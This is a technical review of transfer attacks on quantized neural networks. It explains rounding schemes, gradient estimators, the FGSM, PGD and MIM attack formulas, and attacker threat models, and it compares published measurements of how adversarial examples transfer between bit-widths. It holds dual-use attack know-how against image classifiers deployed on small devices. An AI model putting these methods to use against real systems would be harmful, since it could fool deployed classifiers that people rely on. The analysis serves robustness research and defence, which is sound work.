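# Quantization-aware surrogate models for transfer attacks on quantized neural networks

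## Quantized networks and transfer attacks

A neural network computes its output using stored numbers called weights and intermediate values called activations, which each layer passes to the next. During training, both are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers, known as "full precision". Quantization represents them with fewer bits, most often 8 and sometimes only 1 or 2, so that the network fits on a phone, camera or microcontroller. The number of bits per value is the bit-width. Both quantized and full-precision networks can be made to misclassify inputs by small deliberate changes that a person wouldn't notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. An attacker who cannot see inside a deployed network (the target) can craft adversarial examples on their own model (the surrogate) and then try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works only to the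 extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

Adversarial examples can transfer poorly between networks with different bit-widths. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) found poor transfer between full-precision and quantized image classifiers. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposed fine-tuning a single surrogate at more than one precision to avoid this problem. Both results depend on how rounding interferes with the gradients that attackers rely on and, less obviously, on how researchers count successful attacks.

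### Rounding weights and activations

Networks are quantized mostly to save memory and energy. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for stored values by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), a guide from Qualcomm's research arm. Multiplying, adding and moving data consume most of the energy a running network uses, and all three take less energy with fewer bits. On small devices memory is also a hard limit. Bernhard and colleagues give the example of the STM32F4, a microcontroller with at most 2 megabytes of flash memory. A million weights would fit in that memory at 8 bits, where they take 1 megabyte, but not at 32 bits, where they take 4. Some accelerators, including Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, run only quantized networks, according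 to *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026).

Much of the research on attacks uses a simple rounding rule from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a bit-width n, the quantizer is

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1).

The n-bit quantizer rounds x to the nearest of 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. It multiplies x by 2ⁿ − 1, rounds the product to the nearest integer, and divides by 2ⁿ − 1. For x = 0.40 at 2 bits, the product is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, which rounds to 1 and gives 1/3. At 8 bits, the product is 255 × 0.40 = 102, so x stays at 0.40. The largest possible rounding error is half the distance between levels, which is 1/6 at 2 bits and about 0.002 at 8 bits. Rounding can erase a small perturbation by moving two nearby values to the same level, or enlarge it by moving them to neighbouring levels.

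Practical quantizers have two further parameters because real values do not all lie between 0 and 1. Nagel and colleagues write a real number x as approximately s(k − z), where k is the stored integer, the scale factor s is the width of one step, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents zero. Q is the special case with s = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) and z = 0. A smaller s gives finer rounding but a shorter range, and values outside that range are clipped. If most activations in a layer stay below 6 but one reaches 60, covering all of them requires steps ten times wider than covering only those below 6, which makes the rounding coarser for every activation.

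Weights stay fixed after training, so the developer can round them once and store the result. Activations change with every input, so the device has to round them each time it runs, using a range chosen in advance from sample data. In DoReFa-Net, Zhou and colleagues pass the activations through a function that keeps them between 0 and 1, then apply Q. They rescale the weights to the same interval before applying Q, then rescale the result to the range from −1 to 1. In most of their experiments they leave the weights of the first and last layers unrounded, as do Bernhard and colleagues. A "2-bit network" in this literature is therefore rarely 2-bit throughout, and the input image is not rounded this coarsely either. Bernhard and colleagues also distinguish "weight quantization", which leaves the activations in full precision, from "full quantization", which rounds both.

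There are two ways to quantize a network. Post-training quantization (PTQ) takes a trained model and chooses good rounding parameters using a small calibration set. Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains or fine-tunes the model with rounding already in place, so that the weights adapt to it. In Yang and colleagues' description, both methods minimize the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, but QAT adjusts the weights and rounding parameters together on the whole training set, while PTQ adjusts only the rounding parameters.

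PTQ takes little compute and is usually good enough at 8 bits. Nagel and colleagues rounded only the activations of MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. With the best of the range-setting methods they tried, accuracy fell from 71.72% in full precision to 71.36% at 8 bits, 68.85% at 6 and 30.94% at 4. PTQ can also fail at 8 bits. When they quantized the whole network to 8 bits without further precautions, accuracy dropped to 0.12%, and they had to rebalance weights and biases between neighbouring layers to bring it back to 70.92%. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in much larger models, with PTQ competitive at 8 bits but degrading sharply below 4. Networks at 2 or 3 bits are therefore usually produced with QAT.

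Quantized networks can run on integer hardware or be simulated in floating point. An integer chip multiplies 8-bit integers, sums the products in a 32-bit accumulator and converts the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, designed such a scheme at Google, together with a training procedure to preserve accuracy. Researchers more often simulate integer arithmetic on ordinary graphics processors with "fake quantization", which keeps every number as a 32-bit float but rounds it to one of the allowed levels. The simulation is close but not exact. According to Nagel and colleagues, even adding two branches of a network is difficult to simulate accurately when their ranges differ, and Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware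 Training*, note that a chip's accumulators may overflow even when the simulated network is accurate. An attack that succeeds on a simulated target will probably also succeed on the chip, but this remains an assumption until it is tested there.

### A derivative for a staircase

Training improves a network by computing how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, then moving each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding breaks this computation because the graph of Q is a staircase. At 2 bits, Q stays at 1/3 for every x from 1/6 up to 1/2, where it jumps to 2/3. Its derivative is zero on the flat part and does not exist at the jump. A weight of 0.40 lies on the flat part, so its gradient would be zero and training would not move it.

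The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator (STE). The forward pass rounds as normal; the backward pass treats rounding as if it were the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The idea appears in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), with credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. If q = Q(x, n) and L is the loss, the chain rule becomes

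∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂q)(∂q/∂x) ≈ (∂L/∂q) · 1.

Suppose that L = (q − 1)² and x = 0.40 at 2 bits, so that q = 1/3. Then ∂L/∂q = 2(1/3 − 1) = −4/3. The true derivative of L with respect to x is −4/3 × 0 = 0, but the STE gives −4/3. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises x to about 0.53, which rounds to 2/3, and the loss falls from 4/9 to 1/9. With a step of size 0.01, x would reach only 0.413 and still round to 1/3. As Song and colleagues explain, QAT keeps a full-precision "master" copy of the weights so that these small updates can accumulate until a weight crosses to the next level. The common version of the STE sets the derivative to zero for values beyond the clipping range.

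The 2013 paper notes that the estimator is biased, and that its sign is correct for a single layer but not guaranteed to be correct through several. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the instability of training at 2 to 4 bits to this mismatch between the forward and backward passes. They replace the STE's constant derivative of 1 with a smooth periodic function that includes the STE as a special case.

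An attack differentiates the same loss, but with respect to the image's pixels instead of the weights. If the surrogate has rounded weights and full-precision activations, the weights are constants during the attack and the gradient can be computed as usual. If the activations are rounded too, the paths from the loss back to the pixels pass through staircase functions, so the attacker can't get exact gradients and needs an approximation such as the STE. Bernhard and colleagues had already used the STE to attack quantized models in 2019. Huckelberry and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they treat the staircase as the barrier that has kept gradient attacks away from quantized networks. They avoid it by using an unquantized surrogate.

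### Crafting the adversarial example

Let f be a classifier that assigns the correct label y to an image x. An untargeted adversarial example is an image x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ y; for a targeted one, f must output a particular wrong label. "Close" nearly always means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed perturbation budget, ε. On the usual 0–255 pixel scale, a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel of value 100 take any value from 92 to 108. Yang and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and 16/255 for ImageNet.

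The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where it originated, the rule is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so it changes each pixel's value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

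xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from random points inside the permitted region and regard it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The same procedure started from the clean image is called the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterative FGSM.

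Strength against the surrogate is a different thing from transfer, however. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that an iterative attack climbs greedily towards whatever point the surrogate finds most confusing, and that such points often reflect peculiarities of that one model. Their momentum iterative method (MIM) keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting at zero, and follows its sign:

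gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives each step a similar weight, and μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient to retain. With T steps, α is ε/T, so the total change cannot exceed the budget. Dong and colleagues use ten steps, a budget of 16/255 and μ = 1, which makes g the sum of all the normalized gradients so far. In their test, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, one-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and a second network, Inception v4, on 28.2%. Iterative FGSM fooled the surrogate on 100% of images, but its rate on the second network fell to 22.8%. MIM also fooled the surrogate on 100% and raised the rate on the second network to 48.8%. Both networks were full-precision models, so these differences in transfer come from the crafting method, not from bit-width.

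### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can differentiate through it directly. A transfer attack belongs to the black-box setting, and in its strict form the attacker doesn't know the target's weights, architecture, or bit-width. In the stricter of two variants, the attacker cannot query the target, and so prepares the images offline and submits them once. In the other, the attacker may send images to the target beforehand and see the label it gives each one, but not the confidence scores.

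The choice of surrogate depends on whether the attacker can query the target. Without queries, the attacker trains on public data with the correct labels, as Yang and colleagues do. Such a surrogate resembles the target only because both have learned the same task, perhaps from the same pictures. With queries, the attacker can collect the target's predictions and train the surrogate to reproduce them, including the errors. The images need no labels, since the target supplies them. In 2017, Dong and colleagues dismissed an earlier version of this approach as impractical because it needed full confidence scores and an enormous number of queries, especially for ImageNet. That objection is now weaker for small images. Huckelberry and colleagues train their surrogates on 50,000 predicted labels from the target, without confidence scores. They assume an attacker with temporary physical access to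 the device, who feeds in images in place of the camera's signal and reads the predicted class from an output pin.

Few experiments keep to the strict form throughout. Bernhard and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and has the same training data, partly because developers widely reuse popular designs such as the ResNet family. Huckelberry and colleagues withhold the architecture but let the attacker know that the target uses 8-bit integers. That seems fair for a chip that supports only 8-bit integers, since the manufacturer's documentation reveals the bit-width. Yang and colleagues hold that an attacker has no portable way to detect the bit-width, which is more plausible when the hardware supports several. The attacker's gain from a surrogate that covers more than one precision depends on which of these situations applies.

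### Counting successes

Most results use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two add up to 100% on the same set of images. Some authors, including Huckelberry and colleagues, also report the accuracy reduction, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the adversarial accuracy.

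An attack's measured success rate depends on which images are counted. Classifiers make errors even without an attack, and coarsely quantized ones tend to make more. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bernhard and colleagues, the full-precision model classified 89% of the clean test images correctly, and the model with 1-bit weights and activations classified 79% correctly. If every image is included, these ordinary errors are counted as successful attacks. As an example with invented numbers close to these, suppose an attack on 1,000 images fools each target model on exactly half of the images it had classified correctly, and the images it had misclassified stay misclassified.

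| Invented example | 32-bit target | 1-bit target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 450 | 400 |
| Wrong after the attack, all images | 550 | 600 |
| Success rate, all images | 55% | 60% |
| Adversarial accuracy, all images | 45% | 40% |
| Accuracy reduction | 45 points | 40 points |
| Success rate, initially correct images only | 50% | 50% |

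The first success rate makes the 1-bit target look easier to fool, although the attack worked equally well on both targets. The accuracy reduction makes it look harder to fool, because it has fewer correct answers to lose. The first success rate can even reverse a ranking. If the attack had changed only 45% of the 1-bit target's correct answers to wrong ones, that rate would count the 200 images already misclassified plus 360 new errors, for a total of 560, or 56%. This is still higher than the other target's 55%, even though the attack was more effective against the other target.

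Dong and colleagues avoid counting a target's ordinary errors as successful attacks by testing only on images that all their models classify correctly. They consider success on other images to mean little. This selects somewhat easier images. Yang and colleagues craft their CIFAR-10 examples from the full test set of 10,000 images, so a target's ordinary errors count toward the success rate unless someone removes them first.

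Comparisons between two surrogates against one target are less distorted. If the target misclassifies a share e of the clean images and an attack fools it on a share s of the rest, the success rate over all images is e + (1 − e)s. The term e is the same for both surrogates and cancels, so the difference between their success rates shrinks only by the factor 1 − e. If e is 20%, a real advantage of 10 points appears as 8.

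## First measurements of transfer between precisions, 2018 to 2020

Two early studies of transfer between full-precision and quantized networks reached opposite conclusions. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, first circulated in 2018, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) concluded that adversarial examples "remain transferable" between the two. Bernhard and colleagues reported "very poor transferability" a year later. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because the two groups mostly tested different bit-widths and produced their quantized networks in different ways. How the networks were produced may matter as much as the rounding itself.

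### Quantized copies of one baseline

Zhao and colleagues worried about attacks on firms that compress a public model to run on a cheap device. An attacker could download the public model, craft adversarial examples on it and use them against the device. An attacker could also buy the device, extract the compressed model and use it to attack the full model behind the firm's other products. The study tested both directions and, for comparison, attacked each compressed network directly.

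The study used two small classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 parameters and reaches 99.36% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CifarNet has 1.3 million parameters and reaches 85.93% on CIFAR-10. Both weights and activations were fixed-point numbers, which split their bits between an integer part and a fraction. A 4-bit number had 1 integer bit and 3 fraction bits, so its 16 levels were 1/8 apart and covered an interval of width 2. An 8-bit number had 2 integer bits, which gave steps of 1/64 and an interval of width 4. All other bit-widths had 4 integer bits and an interval of width 16. Comparing the 4-bit format with the widest formats therefore mixes two effects, because the 4-bit format has both coarser steps and a narrower range.

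Zhao and colleagues started every quantized network from the weights of the full-precision baseline. After rounding, they fine-tuned each LeNet5 network for 350 passes through the training data and each CifarNet network for 300.

They used three iterative attacks. The first was iterative FGSM, with ε = 0.02 and 12 steps. The second follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The third, DeepFool, moves an image towards the nearest boundary between two classes and so tends to make very small changes. They wanted a lower limit on transfer, so they chose attacks that transfer badly.

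Above 8 bits, the bit-width made almost no difference in either direction. With fewer bits, the attacked networks kept somewhat more of their accuracy in both directions, though the second attack behaved differently on LeNet5. Zhao and colleagues call the protection against iterative FGSM "only marginal" and attribute it more to the lost integer bits than to the lost fraction bits. DeepFool did worse and struggled to fool the quantized networks at all. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't state accuracies or quantify "marginal" in the text.

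Zhao and colleagues do report numbers for one control. They trained two full-precision networks from different random starting weights and tested DeepFool examples from one on the other. Only 7% transferred for LeNet5 and 60% for CifarNet, so a second training run can block many adversarial examples without any change of precision. They close by warning that a single adversarial example may defeat "many classifiers of the same heritage", a description that fits their quantized networks.

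### Low-bit networks with their own training

Bernhard and colleagues quantized networks to as little as 1 bit. They trained with rounding in place and do not mention starting from full-precision weights. At 1 bit they used two older methods, Binary Connect and Binary Net, which restrict values to −1 and 1. From 2 to 4 bits they used the DoReFa-Net quantizer. All the networks for a given dataset had the same design, a plain stack of six convolutional layers followed by dense layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

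FGSM and BIM had a budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. The study also used Carlini-Wagner, SPSA and ZOO. Carlini-Wagner has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change, measured as Euclidean distance, that raises a wrong class's score above the correct class's score by a chosen margin κ, called the confidence. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, without differentiating the network. ZOO also estimates the gradient from outputs, but one pixel value at a time. ZOO examples made on the full-precision network hardly transferred, leaving every quantized CIFAR-10 target with at least 76% accuracy, so the table below omits them. Bernhard and colleagues ran every attack except FGSM on 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone can shift a result by about 3 points.

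The table gives the adversarial accuracy, in percent, of target networks with both weights and activations rounded, attacked with examples generated on the full-precision network. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| | 32-bit source itself | 1-bit target | 2-bit target | 3-bit target | 4-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, no attack | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 58 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
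| BIM | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 64 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| SPSA | 0 | 64 | 28 | 38 | 23 |
| **SVHN**, no attack | 96 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| FGSM | 29 | 63 | 54 | 54 | 53 |
| BIM | 5 | 71 | 54 | 55 | 53 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 59 | 26 | 27 | 23 |
| SPSA | 1 | 64 | 40 | 42 | 43 |

Transfer is poor compared with the first column. BIM leaves the source with 7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the 2-bit target with 32%. The attack still does a lot of damage in absolute terms. The 4-bit target falls from 88% to 26%, losing about 70% of its correct answers to examples made on a different network. On SVHN, the 2- to 4-bit targets lose a little over 40% of their correct answers. Only the 1-bit targets resist the attack well, losing about a fifth of their correct answers on either dataset.

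The 1-bit network's resistance comes from rounding its activations. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights to 1 bit and kept the activations in full precision, BIM examples from the full-precision network reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 28%, compared with 64% when both were rounded. At 2 and 4 bits, rounding the activations as well changed accuracy under BIM by only one percentage point, but at 3 bits it raised accuracy from 29% to 38%.

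The study also used each quantized network as the source. These are the remaining accuracies, in percent, for BIM on CIFAR-10, with weights and activations both rounded:

| Source | 32-bit target | 1-bit target | 2-bit target | 3-bit target | 4-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| 1-bit | 88 | 66 | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| 2-bit | 30 | 68 | 6 | 39 | 20 |
| 3-bit | 38 | 67 | 35 | 11 | 33 |
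| 4-bit | 32 | 69 | 26 | 42 | 6 |

The 1-bit network is close to useless as a surrogate. Its BIM examples lower the full-precision network's accuracy by only one percentage point, but they barely work on the 1-bit network itself, so there is little to transfer. SPSA is a fairer test because it cuts the 1-bit network's own accuracy to 16%. Its examples still leave the full-precision network at 81%, so the attack works on the surrogate but fails to transfer.

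Among the other networks, transfer does not follow the difference between bit-widths. Examples from the 2-bit network work much better on the 4-bit network (20%) than on the 3-bit one (39%). The 3-bit network is a difficult target for all the others and a mediocre source. Since Bernhard and colleagues describe only one network for each setting, this could be an accident of one training run rather than an effect of 3-bit precision. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks are slightly better surrogates for each other than the full-precision network is for either, by 6 points in both cases. With 1,000 images that is a small advantage, but it is consistent with the later proposal to attack from a low-bit surrogate.

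Bernhard and colleagues report one exception to the poor transfer: the Carlini-Wagner attack transfers better than the others, though with larger distortion. They tried κ from 5 to 25 and kept the best result for each source. On SVHN, Carlini-Wagner leaves the 2- to 4-bit targets with 23% to 27% accuracy, while BIM leaves them with 53% to 55%. On CIFAR-10 with the full-precision source, however, BIM does slightly better at all three bit-widths. Carlini-Wagner's average largest pixel change on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.04 in the white-box attack to 0.07 in the successful transfers, more than twice the budget for BIM. Its average Euclidean distance also rises, from 0.58 to 0.82, but stays below BIM's 1.17 because it changes some pixels a great deal and most of them very little. Carlini-Wagner transfers poorly when the source is the 1-bit network. The full-precision network still classifies 77%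 of the images correctly, and the successful examples contain pixel changes above 0.2, which a person would notice.

The paper explains the poor transfer by quantization shift and gradient misalignment, and proposes a defence that combines several precisions.

### One perturbation for every image

In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) studied universal perturbations, a harder kind of attack in which the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. The attacker computes the pattern once, in advance, so they need no computing power during the attack. This suits attacks on cameras and other small devices.

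The target in all these experiments was a ResNet-18 classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Matachana and colleagues trained versions with weights and activations at 2, 3 and 4 bits, and kept the first and last layers at 8 bits. Their quantizer uses unevenly spaced levels, each a sum of powers of two. On CIFAR-10 the full-precision network was 94.0% accurate, and the quantized ones were between 90.5% and 92.6%. They generated the perturbations with a version of PGD that raises the loss over whole batches of images, using a budget of 10/255 for the transfer tests.

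On CIFAR-10, transfer from full precision worked better than attacking the quantized networks directly. Perturbations computed on a quantized network fooled that network on 54% to 63% of the images. Perturbations from the full-precision network, or from networks pruned after training, fooled the quantized networks on 67% or more. These rates include at most 9.5 percentage points of ordinary errors. Matachana and colleagues conclude that the quantized networks only looked robust because of gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were a poor guide for the attacker. Perturbations from the quantized networks had limited effect on the full-precision one. On SVHN, quantization made little difference to robustness.

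Matachana and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues. The results also fit part of what Bernhard and colleagues measured, since transfer at 1 bit was uneven in the same direction. BIM examples from the full-precision network lowered the 1-bit network's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 15 points, while examples from the 1-bit network lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 1 point. An attacker who picks a low-bit surrogate to match a low-bit target may therefore lose more from bad gradients than they gain from matching the precision.

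### Sources of the disagreement

| | Zhao and colleagues | Bernhard and colleagues | Matachana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-widths | 4 and above | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Rounded values | Weights and activations | Weights, or weights and activations | Weights and activations |
| Low-bit networks | Fine-tuned from the baseline | Trained with rounding | Trained with rounding |
| Attack | Separate change for each image | Separate change for each image | One change for all images |
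| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, SVHN |
| Architecture of source and target | Same | Same | Same |

Bit-width explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, which overlap only at 4 bits. The best evidence for easy transfer comes from networks with more than 8 bits, where rounding changes very little, and the best evidence against it comes from 1-bit networks. At 4 bits, one paper reports a marginal loss of transfer. The other also reports a loss, but the attack still makes the target misclassify most of the inputs it would otherwise get right. "Remain transferable" and "very poor" could both describe that result, depending on whether the reader compares it with no attack or with a white-box attack.

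Both studies rounded the activations, so activation rounding cannot explain the conflict. It does make a difference within the results of Bernhard and colleagues, mainly at 1 bit.

Attack strength could explain part of the difference, but the comparison is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues' description of their attack and their algorithm seem to differ. They write that they keep each new image within ε of the previous one, which over 12 steps of 0.02 would allow a total change of 0.24, a very strong attack. The notation in their algorithm suggests the usual rule, which limits the total change from the original image to 0.02. BIM in the other study was somewhat weak for its budget. It took 100 steps of 0.0003, so a pixel reached the limit of 0.03 only if all its steps went in the same direction. The average Euclidean distance from the original image was 1.17, compared with 1.65 for FGSM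 under the same limit.

The dataset affected transfer more than any change in bit width between 2 and 4 bits, which an average over datasets would not show. BIM examples from the full-precision network left the 4-bit target with 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53% on SVHN, although the targets' accuracy without an attack differed by only 7 points.

The remaining difference, which may be the most important, is how the low-bit networks were produced. A network that starts from the baseline's weights probably keeps many of the baseline's weaknesses, while one trained from scratch may not, whatever its precision. Separating the effect of rounding from that of retraining requires knowing how well adversarial examples transfer between two full-precision networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Bernhard and colleagues do not report this, but Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues measured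 it for other networks in *TREND* (2020).

They trained ten copies of each architecture, crafted PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 on one copy, and measured the share of successful examples that also fooled another copy. They used only images that both copies classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the share was 90% for ResNet18, 83% for VGG11 with batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations during training) and 59% for plain VGG11. With Adam, another common training algorithm, the shares were 98%, 49% and 52%.

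Bernhard and colleagues trained with Adam, and their network, a plain stack of convolutions with batch normalization, is closer to VGG11 than to ResNet18. On their BIM examples, the 2- to 4-bit CIFAR-10 targets lost between 57% and 70% of their correct answers. The two measures and the attacks differ slightly, but transfer can fall this much between full-precision networks too, so the 2- to 4-bit results do not show that rounding was the cause. The 1-bit results are harder to attribute to other causes, because the 1-bit target lost only 19% of its correct answers, while the network with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations behaved much like the others.

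Ravikumar and colleagues ran the same control on Carlini-Wagner examples. Between full-precision copies of ResNet18 trained with stochastic gradient descent, 4% of the examples transferred at confidence κ = 0 and 83% at κ = 30, while the average Euclidean distance rose from 0.18 to 0.99. Higher confidence helps an example transfer to another network whether or not the precision changes, so the Carlini-Wagner exception is not specific to quantization. Only 6% of DeepFool examples transferred, so DeepFool's weakness against quantized networks is not specific to quantization either.

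Pruning experiments by Matachana and colleagues give some support to the role of shared weights. Networks made by pruning the full-precision network after training produced universal perturbations that harmed it as much as its own did. Perturbations from a network pruned during training were about half as harmful. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because the network pruned during training was also much less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 79.5%.

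Ravikumar and colleagues tested quantized networks as well, rounding either the weights or the activations to between 1 and 16 bits. The effect on transfer varied so much with the dataset and the architecture that they declined to recommend a bit-width to attackers or defenders. Transfer dropped consistently only when they rounded the input image to 1 or 2 bits, which is a different operation from quantizing the network.

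All the transfer figures between precisions given here come from a source and a target with the same architecture, which favours the attacker. Ravikumar and colleagues found that examples transfer significantly less well between different architectures, even in full precision. The effect is uneven, with examples from VGG networks working better on ResNets than the reverse. The 26% accuracy of a 4-bit target under BIM on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to an attacker who has correctly guessed the target's architecture.

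## Why a change of precision can break an attack, 2018 to 2022

Bernhard and colleagues proposed two explanations for the poor transfer they measured. The target's rounding may erase the perturbation, which they call quantization shift, or the surrogate's gradient may point in a different direction from the target's, which they call gradient misalignment. They also found gradient masking in some quantized networks, which can make an attack fail even on the network it was made for.

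### Rounding a perturbation

Suppose an activation is 0.40 for the clean image and the target rounds it to 2 bits, which allows only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The boundary between 1/3 and 2/3 is 0.50. If an attack raises the activation to 0.48, it still rounds to 1/3, so the next layer receives the same value as for the clean image. Raising it to 0.52 makes it round to 2/3, so the next layer receives a change of 1/3, almost three times the intended 0.12. At 8 bits the levels are only 1/255 apart, so rounding barely alters either change.

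| Activation after the attack | Change before rounding | Change after 2-bit rounding | Change after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.078 |
| 0.52 | 0.120 | 0.333 | 0.122 |

Rounding does not necessarily weaken perturbations on average. If an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, a change of 0.08 moves it across a 2-bit rounding boundary 24% of the time, and rounding enlarges the change to 1/3. The average change is still 0.24 × 1/3 = 0.08. Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones, and an attacker who works on an unrounded surrogate doesn't know which changes rounding will remove.

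Using more bits can preserve less of an attack. If an attack changes a value from 0.15 to 0.18, then at 2 bits the first rounds to 0 and the second to 1/3, so the change grows to 1/3. At 3 bits, both round to 1/7 and the change disappears. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2019) showed that a whole network's robustness to attack also does not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits.

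In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) observed rounding both erase and enlarge perturbations in a trained network. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and recorded the activations after the first convolutional layer of a Wide ResNet. They measured the perturbation as ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A holds the activations for the clean image and A′ those for the attacked one. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance at small budgets and increased it at budgets above 3/255. The distance can grow while the average change stays the same, because the norm squares the changes and so gives large ones more weight. The perturbation also grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. At least in this network, then, rounding does not typically erase the perturbation at the usual budget of 8/255.

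Lin and colleagues concluded that rounding makes networks easier to fool. Under a direct FGSM attack, their Wide ResNet had 39.3% accuracy in full precision, 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 14.1% with 3-bit activations, although its accuracy on clean images barely changed between 32 and 5 bits. They then trained networks with a penalty for magnifying differences between inputs at each layer. With the strongest penalty, accuracy under attack was 49.1% for the full-precision network and between 49.8% and 51.8% for the rounded ones. This supports their explanation that rounding does harm mainly when earlier layers have already enlarged the perturbation.

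Bernhard and colleagues extend quantization shift to weights. In slides from October 2019, they describe an attack that raises one class's score above another's when the weights are exact, but only ties the two scores when the weights are rounded. The target multiplies the perturbation by different weights without rounding the perturbation itself. Any separately trained network would also multiply it by different weights, so this version of quantization shift is hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference between two networks.

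Rounding should disrupt subtle perturbations the most. *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* found that transfer to quantized networks fell as perturbations became subtler, to as little as 52.05%. This is only weak evidence for quantization shift, because Ravikumar and colleagues also saw low-confidence examples transfer badly between full-precision copies of one architecture.

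### Gradients in different directions

Gradient misalignment concerns the direction in which the attacker moves the image. Let a be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, and b the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient a and the target's gradient b is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the attacker moves the image a small distance r along a, the target's loss rises by about r‖b‖ cos(a, b). If the cosine is 0.1, the loss rises about a tenth as much as it would if the attacker moved the image the same distance along b.

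Bernhard and colleagues computed the average cosine on CIFAR-10 for pairs of networks with different bit-widths. They describe the values as "relatively close to 0", and closest to 0 for pairs that include the network with 1-bit weights and activations. Attacks also transferred worst to and from that network.

A cosine near 0 can still help an attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.1 would be five times that, and an iterative attack can benefit from it at every step.

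The cosine is also hard to measure reliably for a network with rounded activations, because it has to be computed from the STE's approximate gradient. A low cosine might reflect the STE's errors rather than a real difference between the networks. Bernhard and colleagues address this with SPSA, which doesn't use the STE. Its examples also transferred poorly, which they take as a sign that the real gradients differ too.

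They did not compare two full-precision networks trained from different starting weights, so the near-zero cosines between precisions have no baseline and can't show that the change of precision altered the gradients' direction. Two such full-precision networks would probably also have low gradient similarity, because training rewards correct outputs on the training images and puts little direct constraint on the gradients with respect to the pixels. Many successful adversarial examples also failed to transfer between some of the full-precision copies that Ravikumar and colleagues trained, which would be surprising if the copies had closely aligned gradients.

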